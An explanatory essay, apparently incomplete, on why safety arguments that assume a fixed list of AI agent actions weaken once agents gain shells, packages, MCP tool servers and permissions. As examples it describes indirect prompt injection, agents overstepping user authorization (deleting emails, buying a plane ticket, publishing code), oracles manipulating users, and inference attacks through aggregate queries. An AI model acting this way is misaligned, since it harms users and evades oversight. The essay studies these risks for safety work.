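# The fixed action space assumption in AI safety, and how tools, packages and permissions weaken it

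## How a language model agent acts, and what an action space is

The fixed action space assumption is the premise that someone can list everything an AI system could do before it runs, and that the list will stay complete and correct while it runs. Many arguments that a system is safe depend on this premise. It holds for a program that plays a board game, and reasonably well for a chatbot that only returns text. It holds less well for language model agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again. With suitable tools, an agent can edit files, search the web, install software and send messages, sometimes with almost no human oversight.

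### Action spaces

The term "action space" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of a tutorial on the subject, gives the usual definition, which is the set of all valid actions in a given environment. In tic-tac-toe, the first player can mark any of nine squares and the second player any of the remaining eight, and no move can add a new square. Go works the same way on a bigger board. A robot arm's joints can turn by any amount within their range, so nobody could count its possible movements, but an engineer can still state their limits.

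The standard mathematical model of such problems, the Markov decision process, has five components: the states, the actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the distribution of starting states. The set of actions, *A*, is defined at the start. A program can learn which action in *A* works best in a given state, but learning never adds an action to *A*. The program's input at each step is also limited to an observation, which is a description of the state that may leave things out. In tic-tac-toe, the observation is the board.

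For a chatbot that can only return text, an action is a piece of text. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a paper on training agents, writes the set of possible actions as *V*\*, meaning every sequence that can be built from the vocabulary *V* of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. This set is practically endless, but it is easy to describe because every text in it does the same thing, which is appear on somebody's screen. The text may do harm (it may contain bad medical advice, or a program that deletes the reader's files), but only after a person acts on it. A safety reviewer can therefore name the single channel through which the texts reach the world, even without being able to list them all.

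Tools add a second part to the set. In the notation of *Klear-AgentForge* the whole action space is

$$A = A_{gen} \cup A_{tool}, \qquad A_{tool} = \{(f, args) : f \in F,\ args \in Dom(f)\}$$

Here *A_gen* is the text, *F* is a list of functions that the developer defined beforehand, and *Dom(f)* is the set of arguments that the function *f* accepts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also separates text from other actions, on the grounds that text is for a reader to interpret and does not directly change anything external, while the other actions either fetch new information or change the environment. *ReAct* (2022) had earlier formed the union by adding language to an agent's existing set of actions, so that the model could write out its reasoning between actions.

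How narrowly the formula defines the action space depends on *Dom(f)*, the set of inputs a tool accepts. A weather tool that takes a latitude and a longitude accepts two numbers and returns a forecast. A shell tool accepts any command that a person could type into a terminal. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two action spaces. One had eight tools, for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files, fetching web pages, and running commands in bash, a common shell. The other had only bash. Models with a good command of bash worked effectively with it alone, and at substantially lower cost. They could still read, write and search files, because bash has commands for all of that. The number of tools on a list is therefore a poor guide to the number of actions an agent can take. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)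 ranks running code as the most expressive type of action an agent can have.

### One pass through the loop

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Developers now mostly call this software a harness. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model outputs a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. When people say that an agent deleted a file, they mean that the model produced text requesting the deletion and the harness carried it out.

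Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one such request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt containing general instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, the current folder, and finally the user's message. Each tool definition has a name, a description in plain English and a schema for the arguments. The shell tool's arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit.

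The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model returns a tool call with the name `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the folder in which to run it. At this point the tool call is only a line of text that the harness can parse, and the command has not yet run.

Next the harness checks the call. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes lists of tools that the harness approves automatically, lists of tools that it blocks, and a permission mode that sets how often it stops to ask a human. The harness that Fan and colleagues built sorts every action into allow, ask or deny, and also rejects any file path that leads outside the project folder. A denial does not end the run. The harness gives the model a rejection message in place of the result,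 and the model can use that message to work out what to try next. It typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

If the call passes, the harness runs the command and captures the output, in this case the contents of the README. It appends the call and the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the old one unchanged, so it contains the whole history until the conversation grows too long and the harness condenses it. The model might then request an edit to the file, followed by a command to inspect the edit. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place.

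Bolin calls this whole process, from request to answer, a "turn", and says that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so "step" is a less ambiguous word for a single pass. An action space is the set of actions available to the agent at one step.

The model receives a tool's schema and, after a call, the result, but never the code behind the tool. A reviewer who has only the tool list is in much the same position, because the list gives each function's name and description but doesn't show whether the function does exactly what the description says.

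### Tools bring things in as well as send things out

Every tool returns something, so every new tool changes what the agent can receive. Suppose a coding agent has so far received only its user's messages and the files in one project, and it is then given a tool that takes a web address and returns the text of the page. The agent can now send requests to addresses all over the internet and receive whatever anybody has published there. If it looks up an error message, it might land on a page where a stranger has written that any AI system reading this should post the project's password file to a certain forum. That instruction enters the prompt by the same route as the page's explanation of the error. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Whether the model follows the instruction depends on its training and on any filters in place.

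NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reports on a workshop of about 140 experts, classifies internet search under perception, as a kind of sensor, and mentions filters that lower the risk of injections from search results. It also sorts tools by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether they work in trusted or untrusted environments. An agent that does research on the open web counts as read-only in an untrusted environment. "Read-only" fairly describes the agent's effect on the user's files, but it doesn't mean the inputs are safe. It is also not quite accurate for the outputs, since requesting a web address can send text to whoever runs the server.

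### APIs, credentials, packages and sandboxes

Suppose a user asks an agent to chart last month's sales. The figures are in another system, which the agent reaches through an API (application programming interface). NIST's computer security glossary describes an API as an access point with a well-defined syntax. A program sends a request in a set form and gets a set kind of answer.

The sales system answers only requests that come with a credential, such as a password, a token or a key. One of NIST's definitions of a credential is "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority." Many services check only the credential, so a program with a copy can usually do whatever the rightful holder could.

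To draw the chart, the agent may need a package, a bundle of code that other people have published. A program called a package manager downloads packages from a package registry, a server that stores them, or from a mirror, a local copy of a registry. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run package managers and any other command that the user could run from their terminal.

The developer may want the agent to act only inside a sandbox, which NIST's *Sandbox* entry defines as a restricted, controlled environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorized to use. A sandbox often blocks access to the network and to files outside one folder. It may not cover all of an agent's tools. In the version of Codex CLI that Bolin describes, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool but not to tools from outside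 servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### Able, permitted and authorized

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through a folder of old reports and list the ones that could be deleted. The agent is able to delete the reports because it has a shell tool, and the shell has a command for deleting files. The access rules permit it too, because the harness runs commands in that folder without asking for approval and the operating system lets the user's account delete files there. But the user asked only for a list and did not authorize the agent to delete anything.

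*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with nearly the same case. Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete. The agent returns suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and she lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent still did wrong, because an agent that acts for someone owes it to that person to stay within the task, whatever the consequences. Emily had kept the decision for herself, and the agent made it before she saw its suggestions.

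They define the idea precisely with an "authorization contract", which specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the particular actions that are not authorized. They judge completion and overstepping separately, so an agent can complete the task and still break the contract. In one test case, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also publishes sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. Nothing in the test environment blocked the reply. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left such actions possible, because if an access control blocks an action, the test can't show whether the agent would have refrained on its own.

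Different people tend to settle the three questions. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a system around it and connects the tools, and the user who sets the goal. The developer's training and the deployer's tools determine what the agent can do. The deployer sets most of the access rules, although users can often loosen them, and the user gives authorization. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and later discovers that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The assistant had the means to pay and no rule required approval for the purchase, but the user had only wanted ingredients.

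Access rules are precise enough for a harness to check whether one covers a command. The user's authorization usually comes in ordinary language, so someone has to interpret it or ask the user what they meant. For example, "tidy up this folder" may or may not include deleting files.

The answers can also differ in other ways. If the user does ask the agent to delete the old reports but the harness blocks the deletion, the agent has the user's authorization but lacks permission. If an administrator blocks the shell's delete command but forgets that a three-line Python script can also delete files, the agent is still able to do what the administrator meant to prevent.

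Writers use "permission" and "authorization" inconsistently. NIST defines authorization as a right or permission to access a system resource, which makes it a matter of access rules. Zhang and colleagues write that the ability to delete files "does not grant permission to delete them," where permission means the user's consent. The least confusing usage is "permitted" for what the access rules allow and "authorized" for what the user asked for or agreed to. Even then, permission covers only the operations a program may perform directly. In capability-based security, what the program can bring about through other programs is called its authority.

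Organizations have long tolerated a gap between permission and authorization among their staff. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee who is technically able and formally cleared to do something may still refrain because it seems inappropriate or needs a manager's approval. Professional duty, supervision and the risk of losing their jobs encourage this restraint, so organizations can accept giving people wider access than any one task requires. Shajari argues that an organization cannot count on the same restraint in software. If that is right, access rules adequate for a human employee may be too loose for an agent using the same account.

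Shajari's own third question, which is broader than the user's request, is what an agent should be allowed to do at this moment, given the current evidence and the organization's policy. The answer can change even if the agent doesn't. For example, a firm might let a trading agent place orders by itself after testing it in calm markets. If the market then crashes, those tests no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though its model, tools and credentials are the same as the day before.

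## Safety arguments that assume a fixed set of inputs and outputs

Many safety arguments about AI systems share one form. Someone draws up a list of actions, *A*, and reasons as follows:

1. Every action in *A* is acceptably safe.
2. *A* contains every action the system can take.
3. Therefore, the system is acceptably safe.

The second premise requires *A* to be fixed. A reviewer writes the list once, but it has to be complete at every step the system takes, and the system may run for months. If $A_t$ is the set of actions available at step *t*, the premise is that $A_t \subseteq A$ for all *t*. The first premise depends on the inputs. Sending an email may be safe for an agent that has received messages only from its user, but less safe once a web page has exposed the agent to prompt injection. A reviewer who marks the action as safe is therefore also assuming something about the agent's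 inputs.

It is hard to establish both premises at once for a language model. The reviewer could let *A* be *V*\*, the set of all texts the model can output. New tools add no texts to that set, so the second premise is true. But the reviewer then has no realistic way to establish the first premise, because a text that only appears on a screen under one harness may delete a folder under another. If the reviewer instead describes actions by their effects, such as reading a file or sending an email, the reviewer can judge each one, but a new tool can make the list incomplete.

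### Oracles

One way to support the second premise is to lock the system up. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined the idea of an oracle, an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The argument for building one goes roughly like this:

1. The oracle can return answers, and an answer changes nothing until a person reads it and decides what to do.
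2. Physical and software barriers stop the oracle from doing anything else.
3. Therefore, the oracle affects the world only through people's decisions.

The claim about the barriers is the step that depends on a fixed *A*, because one forgotten network connection would add to the actions the oracle can take.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) argues that the danger exists even without leaks, because most oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through the content of their answers. A system can therefore be dangerous even if "returns an answer" is the only item on a complete list of its actions, since that item includes an answer that persuades an engineer to connect the machine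 to the internet.

Nor does the argument carry over to a chatbot with tools, whose harness can act on its output before any person reads it.

### Agents with set channels

In theoretical work the second premise is often true by definition. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which chooses its action at step *k* by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

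The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and *U* is a universal computer that runs *q* on the agent's actions. The last sum includes only the programs that would produce the observations *o* and rewards *r*, and gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler environments count for more. The agent then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to step *m*, assuming it will also choose well later.

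Every "max" in the formula ranges over a set of actions that the model takes as given, and the program *q* receives nothing from the agent except those actions. The agent can't change its own list of actions, or its own reasoning, by doing something in the environment. A safety argument about such an agent therefore runs:

1. In the model, the agent affects its environment only by choosing from the given actions.
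2. Those choices are acceptably safe.
3. The real system has the same channels as the model.
4. Therefore, the real system is acceptably safe.

The third premise is the one that needs a fixed *A*, and it is about engineering, so the mathematics can't supply it.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that real agents are not like this. They compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He is outside the game and does not have to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, is made of the same material as the rest of it, and can change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". They write that embedded agents do not have well-defined input and output channels, partly because a large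 enough environment might contain other copies of the agent, and then it is unclear which actions are the agent's own.

A coding agent can be in Emmy's position through an ordinary file edit. If the file that lists its tools is on the same computer as the files it edits, and its editing tool can open that file, the agent can use one action in *A* to add another, which AIXI cannot do.

Demski and Garrabrant were writing about the theory of rational choice, and they offer open problems rather than a better model. Their criticism means that somebody has to show, for each system, that its channels are narrow. It doesn't show that every real system has loose channels, and a model on a well-guarded server may have quite narrow ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since stated some of the commonly asserted failures formally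 and proved that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history it predicts.

### Shields

A shield is a program that stands between a learning agent and its environment and blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one in advance for an agent with a finite set of actions. In one version the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step. In the other it lets the agent choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The argument has these premises:

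1. A specification states which sequences of events are unacceptable.
2. An "abstraction", a simplified model of the environment, allows for everything that could follow from each action in *A*.
3. The shield permits an action only if it can still prevent a violation afterwards, whatever the environment does within the abstraction.
4. Therefore, the system never violates the specification.

Here the second premise needs the fixed *A*, because the abstraction covers only the actions that its builders knew about.

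In the paper's main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter hot water tank, so *A* = {open, closed}. Water flows in at 1 to 2 liters a second while the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 liters a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because from 94 liters, three seconds of inflow at the full rate with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit. Opening the valve is safe at 50 liters but unsafe at 95, and the shield has to detect the difference before anything has gone wrong.

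Alshiekh and colleagues treat control as a game between the environment and the system. In the water tank example, which has 602 game states, the environment chooses how the water level changes and the system chooses the valve setting. The shield permits only moves that keep the system in states from which it can always avoid a violation.

They prove that a violation can occur only after the environment does something the abstraction ruled out. If that happens, the game counts as won, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Every action is then a winning action, so the shield blocks nothing. If a plumber fitted a second pipe just like the first, with a valve that the agent could also open, opening both valves at 93 liters could add 12 liters in three seconds. The tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed.

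*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) rejects shielding for language model agents because shields require knowledge of how the environment's safety depends on the agent's actions. The paper argues that such agents' environments "structurally violate" this assumption. *AutoSpec* (2026), which is about improving the safety rules that constrain agents, still defines an action as a tool from a finite set together with its arguments.

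*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a method that requires less prior knowledge than the original shields. It builds a filter from logs of agents' actions and their results, without known probabilities, and limits the risk of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task. But someone still has to specify the possible outcomes of each tool call, which for a shell tool means specifying what any command could do.

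Even a single well-understood tool can be hard to judge, because its inputs may be unlimited. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists this among the ways agents strain the classical theory of blocking unsafe actions. For example, an email can contain any text, and only a fallible judge can decide whether that text includes personal information. A filter that relies on such a judge can at best guarantee a limit on how often it will be wrong.

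### Inability arguments

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain the difference between inability and control by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. Answering that the robber is in jail is a control argument, because it relies on restrictions, while answering that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet is an inability argument. An inability argument about an AI system concludes that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed all the restrictions.

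On its face, such an argument does not need a fixed *A* at all, since the conclusion is supposed to hold whatever tools the system gets. The evidence, however, comes from tests with particular tools. Slightly condensed, the premises are:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has worked out ways in which users or the system could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team has designed safer "proxy tasks", such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
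3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will still be unable to do the tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.
6. The red team is good enough, compared with real users and the system itself, at finding dangerous plans.

The last two premises depend on *A* being fixed. One of the paper's sample proxy tasks is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If the system fails, that is evidence about the model with that browser and that harness. To apply the result to deployment, the testers must also assume that no tool or harness built later will let the model succeed.

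Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that red teams will likely not discover the best scaffolding for a given task. They suggest that developers either show a margin of safety, meaning that the system is still far from the dangerous ability, or watch for better scaffolding and reassess. Watching and reassessing works only if nobody else has a copy of the model, because otherwise the developer can't withdraw it. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence but weak in "scalability", because systems able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

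*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works the argument out in detail for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down into risk models. In one, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. For the most demanding risk models, testers should give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding around it, fine-tune it, and keep trying until further effort brings diminishing returns.

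This makes the test set of tools as good as the testers can manage, but it can't include what they don't know about. Goemans and colleagues mention actors who keep their improvements secret, and states that may have private databases of vulnerabilities to train on. They respond by setting the thresholds conservatively. Each time they break a claim into parts, they add a side claim that nothing is missing. Sometimes this is true by logic, as when they divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Elsewhere they assume it without evidence, as when they claim to have identified all the key reasons a test might understate a model's abilities. In their conclusion, they name the "open-endedness and large action space" of frontier systems among the reasons it is hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete.

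The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. According to the template, people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe, and their confidence in it should fall as the results approach the danger thresholds. The margin below a threshold has to cover all the tools that nobody tested. A model far below the threshold may stay there with a better harness, but one just below it may not. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability but that later ones would mostly have to argue something else. The institute still expects the later arguments to contain some inability claims, for example that a system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

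### Harmless actions in a harmful order

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) explicitly includes a fixed action space in its proposal for regulation. Osogami argues that regulators cannot observe the state of the whole world, but the action space "is well-defined at development" and an agent can keep track of its own actions. Developers can leave out inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so that each action the agent can take is harmless by itself in normal circumstances. The remaining danger comes from long sequences of actions.

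Even a tiny action space leaves many sequences to check. An office agent that can read a customer's file, translate a text or email a supplier has 3² = 9 possible sequences of two actions. Only one of them, reading a file and then sending an email, could pass a customer's details to the supplier. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten actions, and in 52,905 of them, or about 90 percent, the agent reads a file and later sends an email. Most of these emails would surely be harmless, so banning every such sequence would stop much of the agent's ordinary work. In general, *n* actions allow *n*ᵀ sequences of length *T*, so eight actions allow more than a billion sequences of length ten.

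Testing each action separately isn't enough to show that an agent is safe either. Shavit and colleagues point out that rare errors can compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

A shield could handle the office agent without examining each sequence. It would only need to record whether the agent had read a customer's file and, if so, block emails or send them to a human for approval. But somebody would have to anticipate the leak. Osogami wants to prevent catastrophes that nobody can specify in advance, and so proposes limiting the length of the sequences. In the simplest version, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take up to *T* actions in a row before a human has to step in. Developers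 would give a regulator a description of the action space, the limit on how long the agent can operate autonomously, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

Much then depends on what counts as one action, which Osogami leaves to developers, suggesting that they might count only actions with tangible effects, such as API calls. One call to a shell tool can run a script containing a thousand commands, so an agent with a limit of ten actions could run ten thousand commands before anyone looked. Osogami's answer is that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety of the individual actions. That makes the proposal consistent, but it seems to rule out any coding agent with an unrestricted shell.

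### How the list goes wrong

A list of an agent's actions can be correct when it is written and become incomplete later. Suppose a hotel's reviewers approve a booking agent that can look up and change reservations. The hotel later connects a payment service to let the agent take deposits, but the service's tool can also send refunds to any bank account. The reviewers were right about the original tools, but *A* no longer contains everything the agent can do. The agent can also gain actions that nobody at the hotel chose to add, for instance by installing a package. A shield built for the original actions would not cover the new ones, and neither would tests run with the original tools.

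A list can also be complete but describe one of its items too narrowly. Suppose a library's agent has a tool described as "add an event to the staff calendar". The building's door system reads the same calendar and unlocks the side entrance during events, so if the agent adds an event for three in the morning, the entrance unlocks then. The agent's permission to edit the calendar therefore gives it authority over the door as well. The intermediary can also be a person, as in Shavit and colleagues' example of an agent that may send emails and uses one to persuade somebody to do what the agent itself is barred from doing. The manipulative oracle is another example.

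A more capable model may do more with the same actions. Suppose a health charity lets an agent query its patient database through a tool that returns only totals. The charity judged the tool safe because its old model used it to report how many patients in each county have diabetes. If a fundraiser asks whether a certain donor is ill, a newer model could request the number of diabetic patients in the donor's village, then the same number without anyone born on the donor's birthday, and subtract the second from the first.

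Shields hold up better than inability arguments when the model is upgraded. The guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues prove does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a more capable agent still could not overfill the water tank, as long as the abstraction was right. An inability argument applies only to the model that was tested, so the charity would have to repeat its tests for the new one. The tool lists from before and after the upgrade would be identical, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

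## How the set of actions grows: general tools, packages and new tool servers

A tool action is a pair (*f*, *args*), where *f* is a function from the list *F* and *args* are arguments from *Dom(f)*, the inputs that *f* accepts. The set of pairs grows when *F* gains a function, and it is practically endless from the start if one function accepts almost any input. An agent can also gain abilities while the set stays the same, if the computer or server that carries out the calls changes.

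### Tools that accept any string

A shop's accounting agent might have a tool that takes the name of a report and accepts only ten names. That tool gives the agent ten actions, and a reviewer could try all of them in an afternoon. A shell tool takes a command, which can be any string. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ strings of 100 printable ASCII characters, and commands can be much longer.

A command's effect also depends on the state of the computer, which is a harder problem for the reviewer than the number of possible strings, most of which are nonsense. The command `python report.py` runs whatever the file `report.py` contains at that moment. If the agent can edit the file, it can change what the command does without changing the command. For the same reason, even a tool with no arguments can be open-ended. A "run the tests" tool looks like one action, but it will run any program the agent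 has put in the test folder, and coding agents usually write tests. An agent with only that tool and a file editor can do most of what it could do with a shell.

This makes access rules hard to write in advance. For ordinary software, a developer writes the rules or an analyst works them out from the code. But an agent in effect writes a new program for each request, so "there is no fixed program to analyze", as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) puts it. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written a rule allowing just those actions before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the rule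 has to change when the agent's prompt already contains text from strangers. Clearing the prompt first would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned so far.

Developers can limit some arguments to a fixed set of values. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, each tool comes with a schema for its inputs. For a tool without parameters, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends a schema that accepts only an empty input, although one that accepts anything is also valid. A schema can limit the accounting tool to its ten report names, but for an unrestricted shell it can require little more than that the command be a string.

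### Harmless tools that leak together

A manager has an agent with two tools. One opens personnel files, which the manager is entitled to read. The other takes a web address and returns the page. A reviewer approves the file tool because the files' contents go only to the manager, and the web tool because it only fetches public pages.

The manager then asks whether the company may dismiss an employee who is on sick leave. The agent opens the employee's file, finds the diagnosis, and looks up the law by requesting a search page whose address contains the search terms. The agent includes the employee's name and illness in those terms, so the search company receives both, even though nobody attacked the agent and each tool worked as described.

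The leak is possible because everything a tool returns enters the prompt, and the model uses the whole prompt to write every later argument. Private text can therefore end up in any later call whose arguments can hold it. The accounting tool can leak very little this way, since one choice among ten carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, but a web address can hold a paragraph of text.

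Two software features can work properly alone but cause harm together, which engineers call a feature interaction. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks of agents come less from individual tool calls than from the way tools, data and contexts combine. Its main example is a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send emails. A user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The paper also cites a case on GitHub in which an agent, following injected instructions, read files from a private repository and published their contents.

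A new tool can combine with every tool the agent already has. Adding one tool to a set of 20 creates 41 new two-call sequences. A reviewer who examines only the new tool checks none of these sequences.

Doshi and colleagues propose identifying what could go wrong with a particular agent, then writing rules about which data may reach which tool, and in what order. Software outside the agent would check each call and block it, allow it or ask the user. It could also require a call, such as an email to every attendee after a meeting moves. The rules need labels, such as one marking an event's title as private. MCP offers only optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues would require each server to state what its tools can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output.

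Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of such a system, not on a running agent. Without the rules, an automatic analyzer quickly found leaks. With them, it found none in any sequence up to a set length. That result applies only to the tools in the model, so a new tool would need labels and a fresh analysis. They chose an agent with a single job because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose one.

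### Tools the model writes or looks up

Some researchers removed the fixed list on purpose. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2025) argued in *DynaSaur* that predefined actions limit what an agent can plan and do, and that people have to think of and program every one. Their agent writes a Python function when it needs a new action, runs it, and stores it for later use. According to the first version of *DynaSaur*, from November 2024, this let the agent recover when no predefined action fitted the task or when one failed in an unforeseen case. At the time, the system led the public leaderboard of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

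A stored function does not let the agent do anything it could not already do with the Python interpreter. But once the agent adds its own functions to the list of tools, the list no longer limits what the agent can do and instead records some of what it has done so far. A function written for one task may also run later in another where its assumptions are wrong.

Tool search is now more common and affects the list much less. The definitions of 50 tools can use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*, and some agents have thousands of tools. With tool search, the model starts with a search function and perhaps a few common tools. When it needs another tool, it searches the catalog and receives the definitions of the best matches. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5, a 2025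 model, from 79.5 to 88.1 percent.

The developer has the whole catalog of tools before the agent starts, even though the agent seems to discover new ones as it works. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* explains that the developer still sends every tool's full definition with every request, and that deferring a tool affects only what enters the model's context. The action space is therefore the whole catalog from the first step. A reader who sees five tools in a transcript could easily mistake them for the complete list, and the complete list may be too long to be much use.

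### Tool servers that change their lists

With MCP, the list can change after the review. A harness connects to a server, which somebody else may run, and requests a list of its tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and schemas, and the model can then call those tools through the harness. Part of *F* for such an agent is therefore whatever the server returns, which may differ on the next request. The protocol's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

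Until July 2026, an agent could even change which tools a server offered. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes a database server that at first offers a tool called `connect_database`. Once the agent has called it, the server also offers `query` and `list_tables`, so one action in *F* has added two others to *F*.

The revision of July 28, 2026, removed sessions from the protocol and forbade this pattern. A server's list may still change over time, for example when the operator installs a new version or the user's access changes, but it must not depend on the connection or change as a side effect of another request. The motive was mostly efficiency, because every sub-agent had to fetch every list again as long as lists could differ between sessions. The database server must now show all three tools from the start, and `query` takes a connection number that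 `connect_database` returns.

This helps a reviewer, who can see `query` before the agent runs. But the databases that `query` can reach still depend on which connections the agent has opened, so each new connection adds values that an argument can take, rather than tools to the list.

A harness can detect that a list has changed in two ways. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog says that, under the new revision, every list comes with a time in milliseconds for which the harness may treat it as fresh. A server can also send a notice when a list changes, but only if the harness has requested that type of notice (Model Context Protocol, *Subscriptions*, 2026). Some harnesses have ignored these notices. In a thread about MCP on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one contributor complains that this breaks useful designs, such as a server that shows only a login tool until the user has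 signed in.

A notice that the tool list has changed doesn't show whether the change matters. In an example from the documentation for the Model Context Protocol TypeScript kit, a server updates a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it". The tool keeps its name but now sends email. The agent framework's rules determine whether an earlier approval still covers it. The server's operator could also change a tool's code without changing its description. The list would then stay the same, and there might be no notice.

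New tools also bring new inputs, because the model reads their descriptions and acts on them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while it runs. Web browsers do this fairly safely by tracking which site each script came from and restricting what it can access. They find that agents have no dependable equivalent of either protection. The 2025 MCP specification directs harnesses to distrust a tool's hints about its own behavior unless the server is trusted. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

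### What an installation approves

When a user approves an agent's request to install a charting package, the package manager can install other packages along with it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard install commands for Python and JavaScript look up the package's name in the registry, work out which other packages it depends on, and install everything. Those packages have dependencies of their own. If each package needed three others, with no overlap, three levels of dependencies would add 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 packages to the one the user approved.

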